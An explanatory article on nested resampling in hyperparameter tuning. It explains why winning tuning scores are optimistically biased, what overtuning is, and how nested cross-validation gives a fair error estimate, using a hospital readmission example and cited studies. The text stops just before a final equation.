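# Nested resampling for hyperparameter tuning: what it estimates, what it costs and why few studies report it

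## What is being measured when a tuned model is evaluated?

Nested resampling estimates how well a prediction model will perform on new cases when the analyst uses the same data both to choose the model's settings and to fit it. It repeats the whole search for good settings inside each round of evaluation. The method is used in supervised machine learning, where a program learns from cases with known outcomes to predict the outcomes of new ones. Its most common form is nested cross-validation, and it matters most to analysts who have too few cases to set aside a large group for testing.

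Suppose a hospital has records on 200 patients, one row per patient. Each row lists features such as age, blood pressure and laboratory values, some of them missing, and whether the patient came back as an emergency within 30 days of discharge. The hospital wants to predict this yes/no outcome for future patients with a decision tree, which uses a series of yes/no questions about the features (is the patient over 70? is the sodium level low?) to sort patients into end groups called leaves. For a new patient, the tree predicts the more common outcome in the leaf where that patient lands.

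An algorithm builds the tree, but rarely from the raw records. The analyst first has to fill in missing values, and may also rescale some features or drop others. In *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters*, Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025) call the algorithm together with these preprocessing steps a learning pipeline. Training the pipeline on a set of patients produces a fitted model, which includes the preprocessing. If the pipeline replaces missing blood pressures with the average, it calculates that average from the training patients and uses the same number for every new patient whose blood pressure is missing.

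A pipeline also has hyperparameters, which are settings that the analyst must fix before training starts. Bischl, Binder and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization*, distinguish these inputs to training from ordinary parameters, such as the questions in the tree, which training produces. One hyperparameter of the tree algorithm is the minimum number of patients in a leaf. If the hospital sets it at 50, a tree grown on 200 patients can have at most four leaves; if the hospital sets it at 1, the algorithm may keep splitting until some leaves hold a single patient. Preprocessing has hyperparameters too. For example, the hospital can choose whether to fill a missing value with the feature's mean, its median, or a value drawn at random from the observed ones. Sauer and colleagues emphasise this kind because analysts who try several ways of preparing their data often do not realise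 that they are adjusting hyperparameters.

A configuration is one choice of values for all the hyperparameters. The hospital considers 20 leaf sizes, from 5 to 24, and three ways of filling gaps, which makes 60 configurations. That is a small search. Sauer and colleagues count 2,100 candidates for a tree with two numerical hyperparameters, one tried at 100 values and the other at 21.

Tuning means choosing the configuration by comparing estimated errors on the available data. In automated tuning, a program does this with a stated search space, search rule and stopping rule, while in manual tuning a person decides which option to try next. The hospital uses automated tuning, in which the program scores all 60 configurations, keeps the one with the lowest estimated error, and trains the pipeline with that configuration on all 200 patients. The result is the final model, which doctors will use.

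### Estimating prediction error

Whichever configuration the program picks, the hospital will want to know how often the final model will be wrong. The relevant quantity is prediction error, the average loss of a model on new observations from the same population:

$$\mathrm{PE}(\hat f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[L(y,\hat f(x))\big]$$

Here $\hat f$ is the fitted model, $x$ the features of a new patient, $y$ that patient's true outcome, and $P$ the population from which both the 200 patients and the future ones come. The loss $L$ scores a single prediction. If it is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the prediction error is the share of future patients whom the model misclassifies. For numerical outcomes, analysts commonly use the squared difference between the prediction and the true outcome. Clinical researchers often prefer the c statistic, for which higher is better. Random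 guessing scores 0.5, and a model scores 1 if it gives every patient with the outcome a higher risk than every patient without it.

Nobody can compute the expectation in the formula, because nobody has data on the whole population. The simplest substitute, counting errors on the training patients, is also the worst. Training fits the tree to chance patterns in those 200 records as well as to patterns that hold for other patients, so the training error is optimistically biased, meaning that on average it is lower than the true error.

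Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, showed the size of the effect with data from CRASH-2, a trial in trauma patients. They treated its 20,207 patients as a complete population, drew samples of 200 to 10,000 from it, and fitted a model of death in hospital to each sample, using four real predictors and ten columns of noise. A model fitted to all the patients had a c statistic of 0.815. In the small samples, the c statistic on the model's own training data ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and was much too high on average. This overestimate nearly disappeared in the largest samples.

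A holdout avoids the problem by keeping some patients out of training. The hospital might train on 140 patients and test on the other 60, but 60 patients give only a rough estimate. If the true error rate is 25%, the standard error is about 5.6 percentage points, so results of 19% and 31% would both be unsurprising. A model trained on 140 patients is also usually a little worse than one trained on 200, so the holdout error tends to overestimate the error of a model trained on all 200. Bischl and colleagues describe this as, in a sense, an estimate for the wrong training set size.

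The hospital could instead use the model trained on 140 patients and keep the other 60 as a permanent holdout. As long as those 60 played no part in tuning, they give an unbiased estimate of that model's performance, but the model is worse than one trained on all 200. Collins and colleagues advise against randomly splitting small data sets because, they argue, it leaves too few patients for either developing or evaluating the model.

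In k-fold cross-validation every patient serves for both jobs in turn. The analyst divides the data into $k$ equal groups, or folds, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and goes round until each fold has been the test set once. The estimate is the average

$$\widehat{\mathrm{PE}}_{\mathrm{CV}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{|T_j|}\sum_{i\in T_j}L\big(y_i,\hat f^{(-j)}(x_i)\big)$$

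where $T_j$ is fold number $j$ and $\hat f^{(-j)}$ is the model trained without it. With five folds the hospital trains five models on 160 patients each and tests each on the remaining 40. It then throws the five models away and keeps only their average error. Simple resampling is the general name for repeated training and testing of this sort with the configuration already fixed.

Cross-validation with fixed settings is still slightly pessimistic, because each of the five models trains on 160 patients and the final model trains on 200. Using more folds shrinks the gap, and ten would leave 180 patients for training. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) simulates an easy case, a linear regression with ten features and 90 observations. Cross-validation, training on 80 observations at a time, gave an average error of 0.859, while the true average for models trained on all 90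 was 0.851. That difference is negligible next to the variation of the cross-validation estimate. It would be larger for a pipeline that still improves a lot with each extra case.

All of this works only if the test patients have had no influence on the model. Data leakage is the use of information from the test data while building the model, and it is easy to do by accident. Suppose the hospital fills in missing blood pressures with the average over all 200 patients before making the folds. The values filled in for each training set then depend partly on the patients in its test fold.

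Computing a simple average on all the data before cross-validation probably does little harm, but selecting features that way can greatly inflate the accuracy estimate. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, describe a data set with 60 random outcomes and 10,000 columns of noise, where some columns will match the outcomes by chance. In their constructed scenario of this kind, choosing the best-looking columns on all the data before cross-validation gave an accuracy of 93.3%, while choosing them afresh within each training part gave 51.7%, about the same as random guessing.

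The remedy is to repeat every data-dependent step within each training part. The rows must also be independent of one another. Baygin and colleagues point out that 600 segments of brain-wave recording from 30 people count as 30 independent units if the model will be used on new people. The hospital's data have one row per patient, so they don't have this problem.

Tuning also depends on the data. Many analysts tune on all their patients and then report the resampling error of the selected configuration (the tuning score) as the error of the final model, even though they used the same test folds to select that configuration.

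### Three meanings of one reported error

Suppose the hospital reports an error of 24%. A reader could take that figure as an estimate of any of three quantities, whose true values may differ.

A performance estimate may describe the one fitted model. For example, a hospital might have data $D$ on 200 particular patients and use tuning to pick a configuration $\lambda$ for a tree. The resulting model has a single prediction error on future patients, $\mathrm{PE}(\hat f_{\lambda,D})$. The data and the tree are fixed, so the only randomness is in which patients arrive next.

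It may describe the pipeline with fixed settings. Imagine that the hospital had drawn a different 200 patients from the same population, then another 200, and had trained the pipeline with the same configuration each time, say leaves of at least 12 patients and gaps filled with the median. Each group would yield a different tree with a different error. The expected error of the fixed configuration is the average of those errors:

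$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\mathrm{PE}(\hat f_{\lambda,D})\big]$$

It depends on the number of patients in $D$ but no longer on which patients they are, so Bischl and colleagues include the training size in their definition.

Or the 24% may describe the pipeline together with its tuning process. In this version the imagined hospital runs the whole search over 60 configurations on every new group of 200. Leaves of at least 12 with the median might come out best in one group, and leaves of at least 19 with the mean in the next. If $\hat\lambda(D)$ stands for the configuration that tuning picks on $D$, the expected error is

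$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\mathrm{PE}(\hat f_{\hat\lambda(D),D})\big]$$

This is the same kind of average, but the procedure being evaluated is larger because it includes tuning. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error* (Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) defines an inducer broadly, as whatever turns a data set into a prediction rule, so an inducer may include hyperparameter tuning.

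A clinician at the hospital wants the error of the fitted model because she will use only that tree. Sauer and colleagues say the same of applied users in general. A methods researcher who asks whether trees beat logistic regression on data like these usually wants the expected error of the whole pipeline, including tuning, because people who take up the method elsewhere will tune it again on their own data.

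The expected error of a fixed configuration matters to fewer people, mainly analysts who set every hyperparameter in advance, based on earlier studies or practical needs. It also matters during tuning, because the 60 scores that the hospital's program compares are estimates of this error, one for each configuration.

Published work often confuses how well an algorithm performs with how well one fitted model performs. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, give the example of a paper that concludes that logistic regression performs well on some problem, which is a statement about an algorithm, but supports the claim with a holdout test of one fitted model. They do not think either question is more important, only that answering one does not automatically answer the other.

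Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved in *Cross-validation* that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error over training sets more accurately than it estimates the error of the final model. Analysts still tend to quote it as the final model's error.

How much the slip matters depends on the pipeline. According to Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues, the gap between one model's error and the average is often negligible when constructing confidence intervals, but it can be substantial for very flexible methods, such as random forests (averages of many trees) with many features. An estimate of the average can also be the best available guess about a single model. *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used simulations with 150 observations to compare a model's result on held-out data with the cross-validated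 average as estimates of that model's error. The average was closer to the truth when few observations were held out, and the model's own result was closer when many were. So the clinician can reasonably look at a cross-validated figure, as long as she does not treat it as a measurement of her own tree's error.

Unlike simple resampling, which takes the configuration as given, nested resampling can estimate the expected error of the whole pipeline, including tuning, because it holds patients out of both tuning and training. In the hospital's case, an outer loop divides the 200 patients into five folds of 40. For each fold, tuning runs afresh on the other 160 patients, and an inner loop divides those into five folds of 32, so each candidate configuration trains on 128 patients at a time.

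## Why is the winning score from tuning too optimistic?

The hospital's program keeps the configuration with the lowest of 60 estimated errors. Each estimate combines the configuration's true expected error with noise, because the 200 patients are only a sample of the population. A configuration can win because it predicts well or because it happens to suit these patients, and usually both contribute. A chance fit to these patients doesn't carry over to new ones, so the winner's estimated error is on average lower than its true expected error.

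### The lowest of many noisy scores

Let $\hat e_1,\dots,\hat e_m$ be the scores of $m$ configurations, and suppose that each score is right on average, so that $\mathbb{E}[\hat e_j]$ is the true expected error of configuration $j$. (The slight pessimism of cross-validation does not affect the argument.) Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_j \hat e_j\Big]\;\le\;\min_j \mathbb{E}[\hat e_j]$$

In any one data set, the lowest score cannot be higher than the score of any configuration. The same holds for averages over data sets, so the average lowest score cannot exceed the average score of any single configuration, including the one that is truly best. The average lowest score equals the truly best configuration's average only if that configuration gets the lowest score every time. Whenever another configuration beats it, the lowest score falls below the best configuration's own score, which pulls down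 the average lowest score.

The size of the gap is easiest to see when tuning has nothing to find. Suppose that half of all patients come back within 30 days and that none of the recorded features has anything to do with it. Every configuration then has a true error of 50%. Its score is the share of wrong guesses among 200 patients, which behaves like the share of heads in 200 coin tosses, with a standard deviation of

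$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{200}}\approx 0.035$$

or about 3.5 percentage points. If the 60 scores are independent and roughly normally distributed, the lowest lies on average 2.32 standard deviations below the mean:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_j \hat e_j\Big]\approx 0.50-2.32\times 0.035\approx 0.42$$

The hospital would report an error of about 42% for a model that does no better than a coin flip. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of configurations and patients, with a true error of 50% in every case.

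| Configurations tried | 100 patients | 200 patients | 1,000 patients | 5,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.3% | 44.6% | 47.6% | 48.9% |
| 60 | 38.4% | 41.8% | 46.3% | 48.4% |
| 1,000 | 33.8% | 38.5% | 44.9% | 47.7% |

The gap grows slowly with the number of configurations tried. Going from 10 to 1,000 only about doubles it, from 1.54 to 3.24 standard deviations. Quadrupling the number of patients halves the gap.

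Real scores are not independent. The hospital scores all 60 configurations on the same 200 patients, and a tree with at least 12 patients per leaf is often nearly the same as one with at least 13, so the two make the same mistakes. If every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, each score is the sum of a part shared by all 60 and a part of its own. The shared part moves every score equally, so only the individual parts determine which configuration wins. Their standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.75 halves the gap, and the useless model scores about 46%. With a correlation of 0.9 it scores about 47%.

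Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, compared testing all candidates on the same items with giving each candidate its own. They picked the best of up to 16 candidates, either variants of a language-model setup or ordinary classifiers, with a fixed budget of test items. Sharing the items made the winner's score less optimistic by a median factor of 4.9. With eight language-model setups and 64 hard exam questions, the winner's score was 3.1 points above the best candidate's true accuracy when the setups shared all the questions, and 18.9 points above it when each setup had eight questions of its own. Correlation explains only part of this gap, because sharing also gave each setup eight times as many questions, which made its score less noisy. Cross-validation normally scores all configurations on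 the same folds, so the hospital is in the better position of sharing test items.

The calculation also assumes that all configurations are equally good, which is the worst case. If one configuration is far ahead of the others, it wins almost every time, and its score is close to an unbiased estimate. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) shows that, for several models that share evaluation data, the bias builds up while the models are close together and becomes negligible once a leader has emerged. The hospital's neighbouring leaf sizes are likely to perform similarly, so it cannot count on a clear leader.

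### Experiments on data without any signal

Researchers can check the argument by tuning on data with nothing to learn. The lecture slides *Nested Resampling*, from Introduction to Machine Learning, do this with a classifier that guesses at random and has a hyperparameter with no effect. On 200 cases, the best of ten settings had an error of 45%, close to the 44.6% in the table. The scores are independent here because the classifier makes new guesses each time.

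Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, ran the experiment with methods that biologists were using to diagnose disease from gene activity. They generated at least 1,000 data sets, each with 20 samples from one class and 20 from another. Every sample had 6,000 simulated gene measurements, and all of them followed the same distribution in both classes. They tuned two classifiers on each data set:

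- Shrunken centroids assigns a sample to the class with the nearest average profile, after pulling both averages towards the overall average. Varma and Simon chose the amount of pulling by ten-fold cross-validation.
- A support vector machine draws a boundary between the classes. Varma and Simon chose its two hyperparameters from a grid by leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one sample at a time.

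Varma and Simon then trained each classifier on all 40 samples with its winning configuration and tested it on 20,000 new samples. The true error was 50% for both, as it had to be. The average tuning score was 37.8% for shrunken centroids and 41.7% for the support vector machine. For both classifiers, the tuning score was more than 20 percentage points too low on over a fifth of the data sets. The support vector machine used only three genes, which they selected again each time they left a sample out. Tuning two numbers was therefore enough to produce the bias, without the common mistake of selecting features on all the data.

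Varma and Simon also argue that the problem is general. If $K$ configurations have the same true error, and their scores are independent and equally likely to fall above or below it, the lowest score falls below it with probability $1-(1/2)^K$. With five configurations, this probability is 97%.

Simulated genes are independent of one another, unlike real ones. Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, kept the structure of real data by taking two cancer data sets and shuffling the labels, which removed any link between genes and diagnosis. One had 62 colon samples with 2,000 genes, and the other had 102 prostate samples with 5,908 genes. They shuffled each 20 times and ran 124 variants of ten classification methods with five-fold cross-validation. The variants differed in the number of genes, the gene selection rule, and a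 few tuning parameters. Boulesteix and Strobl then looked at the result an analyst would report after trying every variant and keeping the best.

The median of that best error was 31% for the colon data and 41% for the prostate data. Because 40 of the 62 colon samples were tumours, a rule that always predicts "tumour" is wrong only 35% of the time, but the winning score was lower still. The median over all variants and shuffles was 43% for colon and 52% for prostate, so picking the winner lowered the reported error by 12 and 11 points. For 124 independent scores, the calculation above would predict drops of about 16 and 13 points. The actual drops were presumably smaller because similar variants have correlated scores.

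Much of the gain came from choosing among the ten methods. With the number of genes and the selection rule fixed, the best error on the colon data was already 34%, and tuning those two as well lowered it by only three more points. On the prostate data, the best error was 46% and the further drop was five points. Tuning a single method could also make the error much too optimistic. For nearest neighbours, which classifies a sample by the most similar training samples, the median error on the shuffled colon data fell from 45% to 33% when the analyst could pick the best of 45 variants.

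Boulesteix and Strobl also drew progressively smaller subsamples of the unshuffled data, down to 60% of the original size. Classifiers normally get worse with less data, but the winning error stayed at 12–13% for colon and 5–6% for prostate. They explained this by two effects that cancelled out: each variant became less accurate, but the scores also became noisier, so the lowest one benefited more from chance. An analyst who looks only at the winning score may therefore miss that the data set is too small. They suggested reporting the shuffled result next to the real one, for example by stating that gene data reduced the lowest achievable error from 31% to 11%.

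In the simulations in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, accuracy exceeded chance only under validation schemes that pooled training and test data. A separate test set gave results at chance level for every sample size. This points to pooling, rather than small samples themselves, as the cause of the optimism. Combrisson and Jerbi had seen cross-validated accuracies above chance on pure noise and concluded that small samples approximate true randomness badly.

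### A wrong score and a wrong choice

In the no-signal experiments, all configurations were equally useless, so the only harm tuning could do was to produce a misleading score. With real data, noise can also lead the program to pick a configuration that predicts worse than another one it tried. The hospital's doctors then get a worse model, and the people who read its report still get a misleading score.

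The two harms can occur separately. If every score is 8 points too low, the ranking doesn't change, so the program still picks the best configuration. In the example with 64 shared exam questions, Viakhirev and colleagues found that the winner's score was 3.1 points too high, but its true accuracy was only 0.4 points below the best candidate's.

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that tuning can overfit just as training can, and that the resulting poor choice of hyperparameters can be a serious problem. They used kernel ridge regression, which classifies a case by its similarity to the training cases, and generated 1,000 data sets of 64 cases from a known distribution. On each, they adjusted the hyperparameters step by step to reduce the four-fold cross-validation error. The average cross-validation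 error fell throughout, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose slowly, because the later adjustments fitted peculiarities of the 64 cases.

They traced the problem to the variance of the cross-validation estimate. An estimate that is right on average can still have its minimum almost anywhere if it changes a lot from sample to sample, whereas a constant error doesn't move the minimum.

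The effect also appeared on 13 standard benchmark data sets. Cawley and Talbot compared a simple version of the method, with one scale for all features, and a flexible version with a separate scale for each feature. The simple version is a special case of the flexible one, so with ideal tuning the flexible version could not do worse. But the simple version had a significantly lower test error on most of the data sets, and the flexible one was significantly better on just one, because its extra hyperparameters gave the search more ways to fit noise. On a heart-disease data set with 170 training cases and 13 features, the flexible version had a better cross-validation criterion than the simple one (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better) but a higher test error (22.8% against 16.7%).

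Cawley and Talbot tuned the simple version, which has two hyperparameters, once on all the available data and then ran ten-fold cross-validation with the winning values fixed. They compared this with tuning again inside every fold. Tuning once gave a lower error estimate on all 13 data sets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. These gaps are far smaller than those on pure noise, but they are similar in size to the differences between competing algorithms, so they can determine which algorithm appears best.

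Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) studied rankings of neural networks in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 models of 40 kinds on two image benchmarks and three language benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 random configurations and picked the best twice, once by validation score and once by test score. Picking by test score raised the reported accuracy for every kind of model, by 0.1 to 2.8 points. The increase was smallest on an image collection of 60,000 examples and largest on a language task with 2,767, as the dependence on sample size would suggest. For 35 of the 40 kinds, the increase was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

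When Fregonara and colleagues tuned all the models on the test set, the rankings hardly changed. Two pairs of neighbours swapped places, and the top model stayed the same on every benchmark. But when they tuned one model on the test set and its rivals on the validation set, 18 of the 40 moved up the ranking. Cawley and Talbot had found a similar effect from reusing hyperparameters across data splits, a shortcut in benchmarking. Three classifiers were practically tied under fair evaluation, but the one evaluated with the shortcut scored significantly better than the other two.

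The two papers differ on what happens when everyone takes the shortcut. In Cawley and Talbot's experiments, it helped some algorithms more than others, and those with the noisiest tuning gained most. In the later study, the rankings held up, probably in part because it used larger data sets and short random searches. Cawley and Talbot's result is more relevant to the hospital, with its 200 patients. Even a bias smaller than the variation between runs does not average out over many studies.

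### How often tuning picks a worse configuration

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, gave the two harms formal definitions and counted how often the wrong choice happens. They follow the search one configuration at a time. After $t$ tries, let $\lambda^*_t$ be the configuration with the best score so far, $\widehat{\mathrm{val}}(\lambda^*_t)$ that score, and $\mathrm{test}(\lambda^*_t)$ the true error of the model it produces. Then

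$$\text{meta-overfitting}_t=\mathrm{test}(\lambda^*_t)-\widehat{\mathrm{val}}(\lambda^*_t)$$

$$\text{overtuning}_t=\mathrm{test}(\lambda^*_t)-\min_{s\le t}\,\mathrm{test}(\lambda^*_s)$$

Meta-overfitting is the gap between a configuration's tuning score and its true error. Overtuning is how much higher the current leader's true error is than the lowest true error among the leaders so far. Suppose the hospital's first configuration has a true error of 35%, a later leader has 25%, and the final winner has a tuning score of 22% and a true error of 27%. Meta-overfitting is then 5 points (27 − 22) and overtuning is 2 points (27 − 25).

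A loss of 2 points matters more in some problems than in others, so Schneider and colleagues divide overtuning by the largest improvement that any leader achieved over the first configuration. In the example that improvement is 10 points, so relative overtuning is 0.2 and the hospital has lost a fifth of the gain from tuning. At a value of 1 it has lost the whole gain, and above 1 the final model is worse than the first one tried.

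Overtuning cannot occur without some meta-overfitting. If every leader's score equalled its true error, each new leader would be at least as good as the one before. Meta-overfitting often occurs without overtuning, because a gap between score and true error that is the same for all leaders does not affect the choice.

To see how often overtuning happens, Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of tuning runs that recorded both validation and test results. The runs came from random searches or from fixed grids that they used to simulate random search.

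| Collection | What was tuned | Data sets or tasks | Configurations per run | Overtuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCNet | small neural networks | 4 | 62,208 | almost none |
| LCBench | neural networks | 35 | 2,000 | minimal |
| PD1 | large neural networks | 18 | 1,300 or more | minimal |
| WDTB | 8 algorithms | 45 | about 400 | strongest for classification scored by accuracy |
| TabZilla | about 20 algorithms | 176 | about 29 | more for neural networks than for boosted trees |
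| TabRepo | 9 algorithms | 175 | 30 or more | in over half of runs, severe in more than 15% |
| Reshuffling | 4 algorithms | 10 | 500 | in over half of runs, severe in more than 15% |

Across all collections, about 60% of the runs had no overtuning. In about 30%, overtuning was mild to moderate, with relative overtuning between 0 and 1, and in a third of these it was below 0.1. In the remaining 10%, overtuning was severe, and the search ended with a worse model than the first one it tried.

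These shares leave out the 38.5% of runs in which no leader improved on the first configuration by at least 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Relative overtuning divides by that improvement, so it is unstable when the improvement is tiny and undefined when it is zero. Some of the excluded runs are harmless because all configurations performed about the same. In others, the first configuration may have been the best and tuning only made things worse, and the 10% does not count these runs. On the other hand, overtuning looks more common than it is because the true errors are themselves estimates from finite test sets. The definition takes the minimum of several of these estimates, which is too low on average by the inequality at the start of this section.

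Even a search with overtuning is usually better than no search. Schneider and colleagues compare an analyst who tries a single configuration, with a true error of 35%, to one who tries ten and selects a configuration with a true error of 22%, although an earlier one had 20%. Only the second analyst has overtuned, but their model is much better.

### What widens the gap

The reshuffling collection covers every combination of four algorithms, three performance metrics, three data sizes and four resampling schemes on ten yes/no prediction tasks, with ten repeats each. That makes 14,400 runs of 500 random configurations, each with a test set of 5,000 cases. Schneider and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the gap between the final tuning score and the test result. The estimated gap was 3.0 points for their baseline, an elastic net (a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients) scored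 by accuracy on a single 20% holdout from 500 cases. The table shows how much each change from this baseline widens or narrows the gap.

| Change from the starting point | Effect on the gap, in points |
|---|---|
| 1,000 cases instead of 500 | −1.3 |
| 5,000 cases instead of 500 | −2.6 |
| Five random holdouts instead of one | −1.7 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | −2.0 |
| Five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | −2.8 |
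| Log loss instead of accuracy | −0.4 |
| ROC AUC instead of accuracy | +2.1 |
| XGBoost instead of elastic net | +1.2 |
| Neural network instead of elastic net | +1.7 |
| CatBoost instead of elastic net | +2.1 |

XGBoost and CatBoost build many small trees one after another. ROC AUC is the c statistic for yes/no outcomes, and log loss penalises confident wrong predictions. Log loss is on a different scale from accuracy, so its row in the table is only a rough comparison.

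Larger datasets and more resampling reduce the gap, as the coin-toss calculation suggests, because both make the individual scores less noisy. For CatBoost with 500 cases and five-fold cross-validation, the model predicts a gap of about 3 points in accuracy. But the model only adds the effects together, which gives poor predictions at the extremes. For an elastic net with 5,000 cases and repeated cross-validation, it predicts a gap below zero. The figures are best read as average effects, not as a way to correct a particular tuning score.

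The same factors affect the risk of choosing the wrong configuration. Using 5,000 cases instead of 500 roughly halved the odds of any overtuning, and repeated cross-validation cut them by almost 40% compared with a single holdout. Choosing CatBoost instead of an elastic net multiplied the odds by five. Longer searches also raised them, but by less and less as the search went on. The ranking of algorithms is less dependable than the other effects, because tree-based boosting was among the more robust choices in WDTB and TabZilla. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) reports an easier case, in which validation and test results improved together over 200 tuning steps with only minor gaps.

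A technique that helps tuning find a better configuration can also make the winning score more optimistic. Tuning programs normally use the same data splits for every configuration, but they can also draw new ones each time, which is called reshuffling. In runs with a single holdout and ROC AUC, Schneider and colleagues found that reshuffling lowered the odds of overtuning and led to better final models, but widened the gap between tuning score and test result by 5.5 points. New splits make the scores less correlated, so the best of many scores owes more to luck.

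## How does nested resampling remove the bias, and when can the outer loop be left out?

Nested resampling removes the optimistic bias in the tuning score by treating the search for a configuration as part of training. It tests each tuned model only on patients who had no influence on its configuration.

In the simplest version, which has no loops, the hospital could train every configuration on one group of patients, compare the configurations on a second group, and test the winner once on a third. Bischl and colleagues call this nested holdout, though most analysts know it as a train-validation-test split. With 200 patients, each group would be too small. Nested cross-validation rotates the groups, so that each patient is used for testing once and for tuning the rest of the time. *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (Tsamardinos, Greasidou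 and colleagues, 2017) derives nested cross-validation as a three-way split repeated over all folds and averaged.

### The two loops

Let $D$ be the data and $\Lambda$ the set of candidate configurations. The program works as follows:

1. Divide $D$ at random into $K$ outer folds $T_1,\dots,T_K$.
2. Set one fold $T_k$ aside and call the remaining data $D_{-k}$.
3. Divide $D_{-k}$ into $J$ inner folds. For each configuration in $\Lambda$, train the pipeline on all inner folds but one, test it on the one left out, go round until each inner fold has been the test set once, and average the losses.
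4. Keep the configuration with the lowest average and call it $\hat\lambda_k$.
5. Train the pipeline with $\hat\lambda_k$ on all of $D_{-k}$.
6. Test the resulting model on $T_k$ and record its average loss.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every outer fold, and average the $K$ recorded losses.

In symbols, the configuration chosen in outer fold $k$ is

$$\hat\lambda_k=\arg\min_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\;\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{1}{|V_{kj}|}\sum_{i\in V_{kj}}L\big(y_i,\hat f_{\lambda,\,D_{-k}\setminus V_{kj}}(x_i)\big)$$

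where $V_{kj}$ is the $j$-th inner fold of $D_{-k}$. The nested estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{PE}}_{\mathrm{nested}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|T_k|}\sum_{i\in T_k}L\big(y_i,\hat f_{\hat\lambda_k,\,D_{-k}}(x_i)\big)$$

With the hospital's five folds in both loops, the program holds out 40 patients in each outer round and tunes on the other 160. It trains each of the 60 configurations five times on 128 of the 160 and predicts the remaining 32, so each configuration's score covers all 160. It then trains the winning configuration on the 160 and predicts the 40 held-out patients. It fills a missing blood pressure with the average from the training patients, 128 in the inner loop and 160 in the outer loop, so the 40 test patients never contribute to it.

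Error rates on 160 patients are multiples of 1/160, so ties are common and the program needs a rule for choosing among tied configurations. Krstajic, Buturovic and colleagues (2014), in *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, choose the least complex one. For the hospital, that would be the configuration with the largest minimum leaf size.

Suppose the five rounds turn out like this:

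| Outer fold | Winning configuration | Winning inner score | Errors on the 40 held-out patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | leaf of 12, median | 23.8% | 11 (27.5%) |
| 2 | leaf of 14, mean | 25.0% | 10 (25.0%) |
| 3 | leaf of 12, median | 23.1% | 13 (32.5%) |
| 4 | leaf of 19, mean | 24.4% | 9 (22.5%) |
| 5 | leaf of 9, median | 22.5% | 14 (35.0%) |

The five models make 57 errors on 200 patients, so the nested estimate of the error rate is 28.5%. The best inner scores average 23.8%, but the program uses them only to choose the hyperparameters.

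The hospital still needs a model to use. Analysts often ask which of the five to keep, and Tsamardinos and colleagues answer that they should keep none. Instead, the program runs the same search a sixth time, on all 200 patients split into five folds of 40. Suppose the best configuration is leaves of at least 12 with the median, which has a tuning score of 24%. The program trains the final model with that configuration on all 200 patients, and the hospital reports an error of 28.5%.

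The program fitted about 1,500 extra trees for the outer loop. These did not change the final model, because the sixth search is the same one the hospital would have run without nesting. Bischl and colleagues stress that nested resampling estimates performance and does not directly help to build a better model.

Nested cross-validation looks simple if one treats tuning as part of training. Tsamardinos and colleagues define a learning method that takes a data set, tunes its hyperparameters by cross-validation, and returns one fitted model. Nested cross-validation is then ordinary cross-validation of this method, and their pseudocode for it takes two lines. Any other search that ends in a single model could replace the inner cross-validation.

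Some software also treats tuning as part of the algorithm. In a 2025 exercise on nested resampling for mlr3, a machine-learning toolkit in R, students predict credit risk with nearest neighbours. They wrap the algorithm in an object called an AutoTuner, which tries 40 random configurations in a three-fold inner cross-validation, then trains the algorithm with the best one on all the data it receives. The AutoTuner behaves like any untuned algorithm, so students can pass it to the usual cross-validation command, which adds the outer loop.

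### Why the held-out patients give a fair test

We assume that the 200 patients are independent draws from the population $P$ and that the program assigns them to folds at random. We start with a single outer fold.

Everything the program does before the test uses only the 160 patients in $D_{-k}$. It fills gaps, scores 60 configurations, picks one and grows a tree. Once those 160 patients are given, the tree $\hat f_k=\hat f_{\hat\lambda_k,D_{-k}}$ is therefore fixed. (If the algorithm uses random numbers, they have nothing to do with the test patients either.)

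A held-out patient $i$ is independent of the 160, so for this tree the patient is like any future patient from the population. The expected loss is the tree's prediction error:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(y_i,\hat f_k(x_i))\,\big|\,D_{-k}\big]=\mathrm{PE}(\hat f_k)$$

This holds for each of the 40 patients, so it also holds for their average. The recorded loss in fold $k$ is an unbiased estimate of the error of that tuned model.

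The 160 patients are themselves one random sample of that size. Averaging over all such samples turns the error of one tuned model into the expected error of the tuning process with 160 patients. Each of the five folds has this same expectation, and so does their average:

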